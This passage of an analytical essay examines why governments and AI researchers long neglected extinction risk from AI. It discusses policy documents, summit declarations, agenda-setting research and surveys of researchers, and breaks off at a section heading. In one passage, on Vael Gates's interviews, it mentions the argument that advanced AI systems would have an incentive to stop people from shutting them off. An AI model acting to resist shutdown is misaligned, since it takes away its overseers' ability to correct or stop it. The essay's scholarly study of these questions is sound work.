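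The argument about policies is the better of the two because it doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely. If the first steps against a large, distant risk are also the first steps against small, present ones, a government can ignore the distant risk for a while and lose very little. The argument fails once somebody proposes a measure that makes sense only if fears of extinction are justified, such as halting development. It also depends on officials noticing when the shared first steps are no longer enough.

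MIRI called the report "very promising", which suggests that the institute was used to getting little from governments. A decade later, Kayser-Bril (2026) claims in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group critical of the AI industry, that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. The claim is wrong for 2016, since the Council mentioned extinction. He is right that such fears did not drive policy, but American officials had considered them and given reasons for setting them aside.

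His claim fits the European document better. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, published in 2021, became the EU's AI Act. The proposal had four stated objectives: safe systems that respect fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors, effective enforcement, and a single market for AI products. None of them concerned systems escaping human control.

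The Commission also limited legal intervention to cases where a justified cause for concern already existed or "can reasonably be anticipated in the near future". This test excluded distant risks of any size, so officials who thought AGI was decades away never had to decide how dangerous it might be. The test is sensible for a law on products, because companies can't comply with rules about machines that nobody can describe. The Commission also promised mechanisms for adapting the law as new concerns emerged.

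### The politicians of 2023

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, campaigners proposed the kind of measure that was incompatible with the Council's argument. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. It asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but also whether humanity should let machines flood the news with propaganda or automate away fulfilling jobs.

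By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures. The total is a poor measure of elite concern, because the public could also sign, and because someone worried only about propaganda had as much reason to sign as someone worried about extinction. The letter cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of language models by researchers with quite different worries. Signing also didn't commit anyone to much. Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who signed, including Musk, kept to the pause.

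The warning drew laughter in the White House briefing room eight days after the letter, but within six months senior politicians were repeating it. The change followed the researchers' extinction statement of 30 May 2023. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recount that UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded in less than two weeks with proposals for governing AI globally. He said scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war", and that the world must take them seriously. Fisher and Severini object that he presented this as the uniform view of experts, who were deeply divided. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank sceptical of these fears, superintelligence also came up that year in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council. President Biden described an Oval Office meeting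 about whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning".

The order of events suggests that the public statement helped prompt politicians to address the risk. By Krueger's account, worry had been spreading privately among researchers since 2021, without any visible effect on heads of government. Politicians spoke up after several hundred researchers and executives had done so publicly, and Guterres explicitly relied on their authority. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also let politicians try AI for themselves, so the statement can't explain the whole change.

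On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole extinction sentence to the European Parliament. Her speech, the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, is a good example of strong words accompanied by much weaker commitments. She said there was a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide the technology responsibly. She then urged the Parliament to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years earlier for other reasons, and suggested an international scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change. The new AI initiative she announced that day was to open Europe's supercomputers to start-ups to train their models.

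Von der Leyen's announcement of more computing power for AI companies was surprising, because she had just ranked the risk from AI alongside nuclear war. She could answer that start-ups weren't building the dangerous systems, and that a scientific panel is a reasonable first step when experts disagree. Still, her speech mainly shows that by September 2023 a leading politician could mention human extinction from AI without embarrassment.

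In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, India and China. They agreed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that risks might arise from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not mention extinction, superintelligence or AGI.

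The discussions were more direct. In the chair's statement, the UK government reported that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) record a call for more work on how loss of control could happen. At another roundtable, on AI's effects on society, participants spoke of an "existential threat to democracy". Counting words in political documents can therefore mislead as a measure of attention to AGI risk. A search for "existential" would pick up the remark about democracy, which concerns a different danger, and a search for "extinction" would miss the Bletchley Declaration.

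Skepticism about AGI persisted in policy circles after the speeches of 2023. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy conversations still often treated talk of AGI as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy", while engineers at the big companies pursued it as an entirely serious goal (quoted in Fisher and Severini). Atkins had described much the same attitude nine years earlier, although the suspicion of marketing was newer.

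### From Bletchley to New Delhi

After the AI Safety Summit, governments met again at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. None of the later names included the word "safety", and the main documents of the first three summits also changed.

| Document | Signatories | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
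| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no |
| Paris Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | no | no | yes |

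The title of the Seoul declaration named innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) gives the number of signatories to both the leaders' declaration and the ministers' document. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) shows that the leaders represented a small group of mostly rich democracies. The ministers' list, reproduced in *DICT Philippines Participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is closer to Bletchley's, but it omits Brazil, China and Ireland and adds Mexico and New Zealand.

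But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that the participating governments also agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced AI models. So safety became less prominent in the summit's title in the same week that governments agreed to create a network to work on it.

By the Paris summit, the priorities had changed as well as the title. The text published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada lists priorities such as bridging digital divides, open AI models and the UN's development goals. The signatories still wanted AI to be safe and secure, along with many other qualities, but catastrophic harm and loss of control were not among the priorities. Business Standard reports the signatories in the table and says that the United States and Britain refused to sign. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open'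 approach to AI* counts 64 signatories, including China and the Vatican. The counts may differ because some signed late.

The Paris statement had roughly twice as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration, but it barely mentioned the danger that had prompted the first summit. Signatory counts measure how acceptable a document is, and most governments can easily accept one about inclusion and sustainability.

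Host countries had a lot of influence over these changes. Britain focused on the most advanced models, while France and India, which co-chaired the Paris meeting, wanted to talk about access and economic benefits. If Britain had hosted all four summits, the titles might have changed much less. But the American position had changed independently of the host. J. D. Vance, the new Vice President, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

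China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm and unintended issues of control, as did Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. This suggests that concern about these risks was not confined to Western governments. China signed neither of the Seoul statements but did sign the one in Paris. It may have left the Seoul statements unsigned more because of relations between the governments than because of their subject. Its signatures also do not show how many Chinese officials were working on loss of control.

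In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both continued to test advanced models. The new names are evidence of the message ministers wanted to send, as the word "safety" had been in 2023. Budgets and staff numbers would be better evidence of attention, though only part of these institutes' work concerns AGI risk.

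### Laws, appointments and signatures

Few of the commitments that followed the speeches of 2023 were legally binding. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, with extra duties for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Its drafters reused Bletchley's phrase "unintended issues of control" in a recital, which explains a law's purpose but creates no obligations. This went beyond the objectives set in 2021. In October 2024 Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, became chair of a working group on the code of practice for those models, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?*, a critical review of arguments about existential risk.

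A more direct attempt, California's SB 1047, failed when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft, would have created an oversight board, required companies to test their models for safety and made them legally liable. Bareis and colleagues write that many saw it as a prototype for national legislation. The state legislature had passed the bill, which is a stronger sign of attention than a speech because legislators had to spend time on amendments and annoy companies that lobbied against it.

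It is less clear that those legislators were thinking about extinction. Commenters on a post by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed about this. One said politicians had understood the bill as an attempt by companies to capture the regulation of a normal young industry. Soares had advised making the bill explicitly about extinction, which he recalls thinking would lower its chances of passing but improve the public conversation.

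Bareis and colleagues make a weak argument that the idea of existential risk has moved to the centre of US policymaking. They cite Musk's alliance with President Trump and the ties of two investors, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, to Vance. But Andreessen has publicly dismissed people who fear AI as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists" (quoted in Fisher and Severini), and Vance expressed a similar view in his Paris speech. Musk did worry about AGI risk and did become powerful, but his access to Trump doesn't show that Trump's staff spent any time on that risk.

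Private concern about AGI risk may have grown while official texts were moving away from the subject. Another commenter on Soares's post thought that the range of acceptable opinion in Washington had shifted "almost entirely as a result of AI capabilities getting better", and that people there had become more receptive to the arguments and more willing to admit that they sympathised. An anonymous comment on a forum for people worried about AI is weak evidence, but it matches what Selman said about researchers in 2015, that better technology had changed their minds more than argument had. If the commenter is right, public statements understated politicians' concern in 2025 and may have overstated it in 2023.

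By August 2026, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence had about four times as many signatures as its letter calling for a six-month pause. The two totals are more comparable with each other than with anything governments signed, and the growth is notable because a prohibition is a much larger demand than a pause. A February 2024 letter that the institute wrote with The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other retired leaders, has only 2,672 signatures, but it came from people with far more experience of power. The signatories asked world leaders to act on ungoverned AI as well as the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

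Campaigners also broadened their case. In March 2026 the institute listed a new Pro-Human AI Declaration among its open letters. The declaration's supporters object to companies replacing people in more and more roles and to power concentrating in unaccountable institutions. They want AI that protects dignity, liberty and communities. Many more politicians already had views on jobs and corporate power than on superintelligence. They included the liberals who, in Atkins's account of 2015, had thought superintelligence was a distraction from those issues.

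## Competition for limited agenda space

The campaigners who added jobs and corporate power to their case in 2026 were competing for politicians' time with everyone else who had a problem to raise. A legislature can hold only so many hearings, so its agenda, the issues it is actively considering, is always far shorter than the list of issues people want it to consider. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk based their public arenas model, a theory of why some problems become prominent, on this limit.

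### The public arenas model

An arena is an institution where people present and discuss problems, such as a newspaper, a legislature, a foundation or a research field. Each has a carrying capacity, which is a limit on how many problems it can deal with at once. A newspaper has limited pages, and a foundation has limited staff to read applications.

There are many more problems than places on the agenda, so people promoting different problems must compete for attention. They also compete over how to describe a single problem. Advocates can present AI to a legislature as a threat to jobs, a source of biased decisions or a danger to human survival, and those who favour one description may make it harder for the others to get attention.

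*The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, an article that applies the model to blogs, explains that advocates need to present their claims dramatically to win attention. They also need to keep finding new angles in current events, because repeating the same message can saturate an arena. Problems do better when powerful political and economic interests take them up. The character of each arena also matters, and Big Think includes the "rhythm of organizational life" among the model's principles of selection. Courts, for example, normally require a plaintiff who has already suffered harm, which makes them a poor place to raise the possibility of human extinction.

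The arenas are also linked, because journalists report on hearings and legislators read newspapers. A problem that succeeds in one arena is therefore more likely to succeed in others. The result is a steep hierarchy, which Geels and Penna (2015) summarise in a passage quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*. A few problems become famous, professionals, activists and interest groups sustain attention to a larger number, and most receive little attention.

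None of this requires anyone to be cynical or careless. Places on an agenda can't be divided as finely as the budget in the allocation model at the start, which a planner could split however she liked, so every risk of any importance got a share. If a hundred problems compete for ten hearings, ninety get none, even if the eleventh is almost as important as the tenth.

Links between arenas make attention more uneven. Suppose a newspaper, a committee and a foundation each have room for one more problem, and two equally important problems are waiting. If each institution chooses by tossing a coin, there is a one in four chance that one problem gets no attention. If only the newspaper tosses a coin and the other two follow its choice as evidence of importance, which is sensible for busy people, one problem is certain to get none. The record will then show three respected institutions agreeing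 that the chosen problem mattered more, even though the newspaper chose at random and the others copied it.

The model's main weakness is that its principles of selection can explain almost any outcome. Human extinction is about as dramatic as a problem can be, which might explain why politicians took it up in 2023. If they had kept ignoring it, saturation or a poor fit with the culture of government could have explained that too. Some evidence also suggests that drama isn't enough to keep people's interest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They found more promise in messages about jobs, relationships and mental health.

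A proper test needs a case in which the competition for space changes while the importance of the problem stays the same.

### How the Olympics change disaster relief

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), the economists Eisensee and Strömberg found such a case in American television news. They studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. For each, they recorded whether the main networks covered it on the evening news and whether the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief. The networks covered about one disaster in ten, and the office responded to about one in five.

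Eisensee and Strömberg looked for events that change how much room there is on the news but are unrelated to how badly disaster victims need help. Comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would be weak evidence that coverage leads to aid, because severe disasters attract both, and officials may tell journalists about disasters they already intend to help with.

The Olympic Games were one measure of competing news. On an average day of the Games, the networks broadcast 3.6 stories about them. The other measure, called news pressure, was the number of minutes a typical broadcast gave to its first three segments, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. On the day in October 1995 when a jury found O. J. Simpson not guilty of murder, the first three segments together averaged sixteen and a half minutes, on programmes that mostly lasted half an hour.

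Two storms in India illustrate the idea. One killed 250 people in 1998, when there was little other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released American relief. The other killed 278 people in May 1999, on the day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks did not cover it, the ambassador did not declare a disaster, and the victims got no US government relief.

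Two storms could differ for many reasons, but the pattern holds across the whole sample after adjusting for country, disaster type, month and year.

| Change in other news | Change in chance of coverage | Change in chance of relief |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster happens during the Olympics | −5 percentage points | −6 percentage points |
| First three segments run 2.4 minutes longer | −4 percentage points | −3 percentage points |

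These effects are large, given that only 10% of disasters get coverage and 20% get relief. They are also large compared with the effect of the death toll. Ten times as many deaths raised the chance of relief by only about ten percentage points, so a disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. At the highest news pressure in the sample, a disaster had to kill about six times as many people as one at the lowest.

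Eisensee and Strömberg checked whether big events might reduce relief by distracting officials directly, rather than by crowding disasters off television. Some Olympics also caused political trouble, but leaving out the Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984 made almost no difference. They also dropped the disasters that happened in the busiest third of each year's news, which left mostly variation between quiet and ordinary periods. The estimated effect of coverage on relief was similar, though much less precise. It is hard to see why an ambassador would declare more disasters when there was little other news on television, unless coverage affected the decision.

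The effect of news coverage on relief depends on the disaster. A catastrophic earthquake will get relief whatever else is on the news, and a small landslide probably won't get any. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that, across all disasters, coverage raises the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points. For disasters that make the news only when there is room, their estimate is around 70 points, but the standard error is 25 points, so the true figure could be very different. Competition for space therefore matters most for problems of middling prominence.

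They also found the preference for drama that Hilgartner and Bosk describe. The networks covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but under 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. They estimated that a food shortage would have to kill 38,920 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic disaster that killed one. They got that number by extending a fitted curve a very long way, so only the general direction of the difference is very reliable. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar bias in 135 million articles published by 466 news sources since 2016. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. But coverage also rose strongly with the number of deaths, so a disaster's importance does affect how much coverage it gets.

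These effect sizes won't carry over to AGI risk because, unlike a disaster, it has no particular date and no victims to film. The study still establishes that a government can treat two equally needy groups differently without anyone deciding that one matters less.

### Advocacy organisations as gatekeepers

Advocacy groups can also take up only a limited number of issues. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), the political scientist Charli Carpenter examines why campaigners secured bans on several weapons from the early 1990s onwards but ignored at least as many comparable ones. Carpenter argues that decisions by a few highly connected organisations are an important part of the answer. These organisations act as gatekeepers because other groups treat an issue as legitimate once a gatekeeper has adopted it. Governments and the people who first raise an issue have less influence on what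 campaigners take up than one might expect.

Her best-known example is autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without human intervention. According to her essay *The Politics of Advocacy*, in World Politics Review, a small group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had been raising the issue since 2004, while the big humanitarian organisations had virtually ignored it. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which argued that such weapons would be inconsistent with international humanitarian law.

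Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign against killer robots. Thirty organisations sent representatives to a conference in London in April 2013, just before the campaign's public launch. Human Rights Watch's *growing international movement against killer robots* (2017) reports that states agreed to begin talks only six months after the launch.

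Fully autonomous weapons still did not exist in 2013. *Losing Humanity* cited predictions that they might arrive within 20 to 30 years. Many experts thought AGI was about as far away when American officials set it aside in 2016, so distance in time alone doesn't keep an issue off the agenda. Carpenter notes that the public was barely aware of autonomous weapons, so public demand can't explain the campaign against them. Humanitarian campaigners chose to seek a ban on these weapons even though drones were much better known and people already blamed depleted uranium ammunition for harming thousands of civilians.

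Reasonable learning may explain part of the change. Military robots improved between 2004 and 2012, and *Losing Humanity* gave other organisations a legal argument they could examine for themselves. Some may also have been in talks before it came out. Still, nine organisations are unlikely to have independently concluded within one month that an eight-year-old issue was worth a campaign. It seems more likely that many had been waiting for an organisation with Human Rights Watch's reputation to go first.

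If that is right, an issue can fail for reasons unrelated to its merit, such as a central organisation's staff being too busy to take it on. Human Rights Watch, for example, may have had nobody to spare for robots while governments were negotiating the ban on cluster munitions that they adopted in 2008. Smaller groups would see only that Human Rights Watch wasn't interested, and might conclude that the issue was weak. In *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks in Battle*, Carpenter therefore urges scholars to look more closely at how central organisations choose their issues, which she thinks explains more than the mere existence of a network of campaigners.

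Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a gatekeeper had good reasons for ignoring an issue. On Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, Carpenter describes how human rights organisations have largely ignored the movement against circumcising infant boys, although it has support from health workers, families and children's rights advocates. The organisations may fear offending religious communities, or they may have considered the practice and judged it a minor harm.

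Winning over a gatekeeper gets an issue onto the agenda but does not guarantee action. According to Common Dreams (2022), Human Rights Watch was complaining by November 2022 that countries had discussed autonomous weapons for nearly a decade "with no tangible results", and it wanted to move the negotiations to another forum.

### Whether AGI risk takes attention from present harms

If agendas are so limited, people who work on the harms AI already causes have reason to resent talk of extinction, and many said so in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess extreme risks, quotes a call in a *Nature* editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* reports that a British House of Lords committee similarly thought fears for human existence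 were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

The claim needs three premises. There must be a fixed total of attention, the same audience must be responsible for both kinds of risk, and the time spent on AGI risk must come out of the time for present harms. Let $T$ be the total attention of some audience, $x$ the part that goes to AGI risk, $h$ the part for AI's present harms and $o$ the part for everything else. Since $T = x + h + o$, any change in attention to present harms must satisfy

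$$\Delta h = \Delta T - \Delta x - \Delta o.$$

An extra hour on AGI risk takes a full hour from discussion of AI's present harms only if total time and the time for all other topics stay fixed. For example, a committee with 100 hours a year might spend four of them on present harms and then add two hours on AGI risk. If those two hours come proportionally from all its existing business, present harms lose about five minutes. If the committee limits AI to four hours in total, present harms lose two hours, or half their time. The worry that AGI risk will distract from present harms is therefore much more reasonable for an AI summit or an AI research fund than for a whole legislature.

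The researchers who wrote for Noema defend the premises more fully than most critics do. They point out that governments pass only so many laws each year and academics can't consider every danger. People take cues from one another about what to attend to, so attention tends to concentrate in one place. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggests that it might concentrate on AGI because stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, though that doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. The volcano figures suggest that this preference for drama can be very strong.

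The Noema article also warns that rules meant to prevent extinction could cause harm. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might make it harder to prevent monopolies. That may be right, but it is a conflict between policies and would remain even if legislators had unlimited time.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a more political version of this argument in AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They accept that work on present harms and work on long-term risks could in principle help each other. But they think this fails when people multiply even a small chance of extinction by the enormous number of possible future lives, because no present harm can compete with the result. They say this way of thinking has attracted "outsized resources". Their examples include $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and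 a fellow it funded in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy.

These examples show that people worried about extinction had money and access, but not that anyone else lost money or access as a result. A donor who funds safety research because she fears extinction might otherwise have given to malaria prevention, in which case her gift took nothing from work on algorithmic discrimination. To support the claim of distraction, Loi and colleagues would need to find funding or staff that moved from algorithmic discrimination to extinction risk.

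Events in 2023 give some reason to doubt that warnings about extinction drew much attention or money away from AI's present harms. Extinction was in the news throughout the spring, but President Biden's executive order on AI that October also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, warned that autumn that talk of hypothetical dangers was drawing away resources and legislators' attention. Yet in August the Ford Foundation had given her organisation $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

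Search data support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics were higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months before it. After adjustment for general interest in AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. For most other topics, the association was too weak to distinguish from zero.

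None of these indicators can be compared with what would have happened without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT had made people far more interested in AI of every kind, so present harms could have gained attention overall but still received less than they otherwise would have. Foundations also plan grants many months ahead, so a grant made in August 2023 is weak evidence about the effect of an argument that became prominent in May.

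*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

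Headlines about existential risk raised the capability rating for existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the capability rating for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 in the first experiment. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result does suggest some distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051). The third experiment, which had more participants, found a small change in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance. The second result is therefore weak evidence of distraction, but it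 is a reason to be less certain than the paper's title suggests.

The online essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as conclusive and calls the claim of distraction "simply" untrue. That overstates the evidence, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what people believe about risks, while the critics were mostly complaining about time and money. A participant can rate both kinds of risk higher because the ratings have no fixed total, but a senator who spends an afternoon in a hearing on superintelligence can't spend the same afternoon on facial recognition. A foundation with $10 million for AI grants has to choose too. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines on members of the public, so they can't show how months of lobbying affect a senator's staff or how a funding panel ranks its applicants.

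The essay's general idea may still be right, since attention to one worry can increase attention to related ones. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster was about seven percentage points more likely to get coverage if the networks had covered one of the same type, on another continent, within the previous three days. They had expected that viewers and editors might tire of disasters instead. They caution that disasters may simply have been on people's minds at those times. If the pattern holds for AI, news about extinction could make an editor more willing to run a story about a biased algorithm, while both displace stories on other subjects.

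Distraction from other AI risks is most plausible when the time for discussing AI is already limited. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers had explained in advance that existing national and international processes were better suited to harms of the latter kind. The summit did little to hinder work on those harms if officials continued it elsewhere, but it may have hindered that work a lot if ministers went home believing they had now dealt with AI. Finding out would require a count of what their departments did over the following year.

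## Why researchers avoid some subjects

Officials can neglect a risk because they are busy with other issues. But the vast majority of scientists at public and non-profit institutions still choose their own work with minimal oversight, as Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, points out in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). So a crowded agenda is a poor explanation when nearly everyone in a field avoids a subject for years.

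Researchers may avoid a subject because they think it is unimportant or hopeless. Even those who think it is important may avoid it, because they might lose their colleagues' respect or have to set aside years of specialised knowledge and start again.

The need to retrain and the fear of losing one's reputation are easy to confuse as reasons for avoiding a subject, because both leave the same gap in the literature. One way to tell them apart is to look at what researchers say in public as well as what they study. Signing an open letter takes no retraining, so the need to retrain can explain why someone does no research on human extinction, but not why she never mentions it. Fear for her reputation could explain both. The difference also affects whether the neglect is a mistake. Retraining can be a good reason to stay away, unlike fear of ridicule, because it takes time and money that even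 a perfectly informed planner would have to count.

### Fear of losing colleagues' respect

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to mark some questions or people as outside proper science. He argued that scientists draw this line in different places depending on what they need to defend at the time. One of his cases was phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull, which anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh worked to keep out of science.

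Anatomists were right to reject phrenology, so boundary work, in which scientists exclude a subject as unscientific, tells us little about whether that subject has merit. Fields also have a practical reason to dismiss some outside claims without a full examination, since examining every one from first principles would leave little time for other work.

Some of what AI researchers did in the 2010s fits Gieryn's description well. Andrew Ng's comparison of AGI risk to overpopulation on Mars contains an argument, that the danger is too distant to work on, but it mostly served to class the question as one that serious people don't ask. When deep learning researchers dismissed Stuart Russell as a representative of good old-fashioned AI, they drew a boundary within their own discipline. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then moved the boundary so that safety research on its example of a cleaning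 robot counted as legitimate, though research on human extinction still did not.

If some members of a field do boundary work, the others have a reason to keep quiet. The economist Timur Kuran, in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, called the result preference falsification: people state in public a view different from their private one because of social pressure. In Kuran's account, someone deciding what to say weighs the satisfaction of speaking honestly against the effect on her reputation. A bare version of this needs only three quantities. Let $v$ be the value she puts on saying what she thinks, $c$ the cost to her if every colleague thought less of her for it, and $q$ the share of colleagues she expects to do so. She speaks if

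$$v > q\,c.$$

With $v = 3$ and $c = 10$, for example, she speaks only if she expects fewer than 30% of her colleagues to disapprove. Suppose she expects half of them to, and keeps quiet. Her silence is a mistake if only a fifth really would disapprove, but not if half would. When most members of a group misjudge in this way what most of the others believe, social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance. A well-publicised survey could end silence caused by a mistake about $q$, but not silence caused by real disapproval.

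David Krueger makes the most direct claim that fear silenced people about AGI risk. He told Canada's parliament that for most of his time in the field, extinction from AI was "considered a taboo topic" and researchers "feared for their careers if ...". He thinks this set back the public conversation by years.

Krueger was there and knew the people involved. But he was also asking every nation to make slowing or pausing AI development its first foreign policy priority, and a taboo would help him explain why experts hadn't raised the alarm sooner. He named nobody who had lost a job or a grant. By his own account, he talked about the risk from AI at every opportunity for over a decade, and he is now a professor in Montreal, where he went to study. His success doesn't show that the risk to careers was imaginary, though, because anyone driven out of the field would be unlikely to address a parliament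 as a professor of machine learning.

His testimony also contains a second explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the first. He recalled, as in *Diary of a Doomer*, that when he entered deep learning "nobody was really thinking about" extinction, and a researcher who has never considered a question has no private view to falsify. Kuran explained how a taboo could lead to this. If people can't safely express a view, it drops out of conversation, newcomers never hear it, and eventually people stop thinking of it. That may describe some old orthodoxies, but deep learning was a young field in 2013, and there is little sign of any earlier discussion of AGI risk within it that a taboo could have suppressed. It seems more likely that most researchers started with no view and had little reason to form one, because they first encountered the idea as something their colleagues laughed at.

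### What AI researchers told an interviewer

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, came closer to researchers' private opinions by talking to them one at a time. In February and March 2022, Gates emailed people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and did not mention risk in the invitation. Gates spoke to 86 of them by video for 40 to 60 minutes each and described the preliminary results in a talk that year, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*.

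Most of the AI researchers Gates interviewed hadn't thought about what the world might look like in fifty years, and Gates remarked that they had no incentive to. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only around 39% had heard of AI alignment. Many were frustrated by how the public saw AI and told Gates that this was not "a Terminator situation". Researchers who are tired of questions about the film have a motive to avoid any subject that resembles it, whether or not they have examined the argument.

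Gates then put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Many agreed, partly because they had seen similar failures in existing systems. Fewer accepted the second argument, that such systems would have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off. Some replied that engineers wouldn't design a system that way, and others said that people could physically stop it.

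Gates eventually interviewed 97 researchers. A little over half said at some point that the first argument was valid, and 30 of them had never heard of AI alignment. Preference falsification doesn't easily explain the silence of those 30. They may have worried about something similar under another name, but they can't have been hiding a settled opinion about a field they didn't know existed. For a large part of this sample, then, unfamiliarity explains the silence better than fear does.

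Gates asked the researchers what would persuade them to work on the problem. Most had little interest in switching fields, which Gates thought reasonable because switching is a lot of work. Some said they would need a specific problem or incentives. Others wanted examples from current systems, or felt they weren't at the forefront of research and so had little to contribute. One had apparently tried long-term safety work and found it depressing without a community of people doing the same. The answers Gates listed didn't include fear for their careers.

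In the full set of interviews, 13 of the 55 people who answered the question were potentially interested in alignment research. Even that share is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen. Five or six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

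Gates thinks the risk is real and often argued back, and the researchers had volunteered an hour of their time, so politeness may have raised the level of agreement. Russia also invaded Ukraine during the interview period, which Gates thought might have made people gloomier. A researcher who feared for her career might not have admitted it to a stranger on Zoom. The interviews therefore can't rule out Krueger's taboo, but they do show that plenty of researchers had other reasons for staying away that didn't depend on a taboo.

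### Whether researchers misjudged their colleagues

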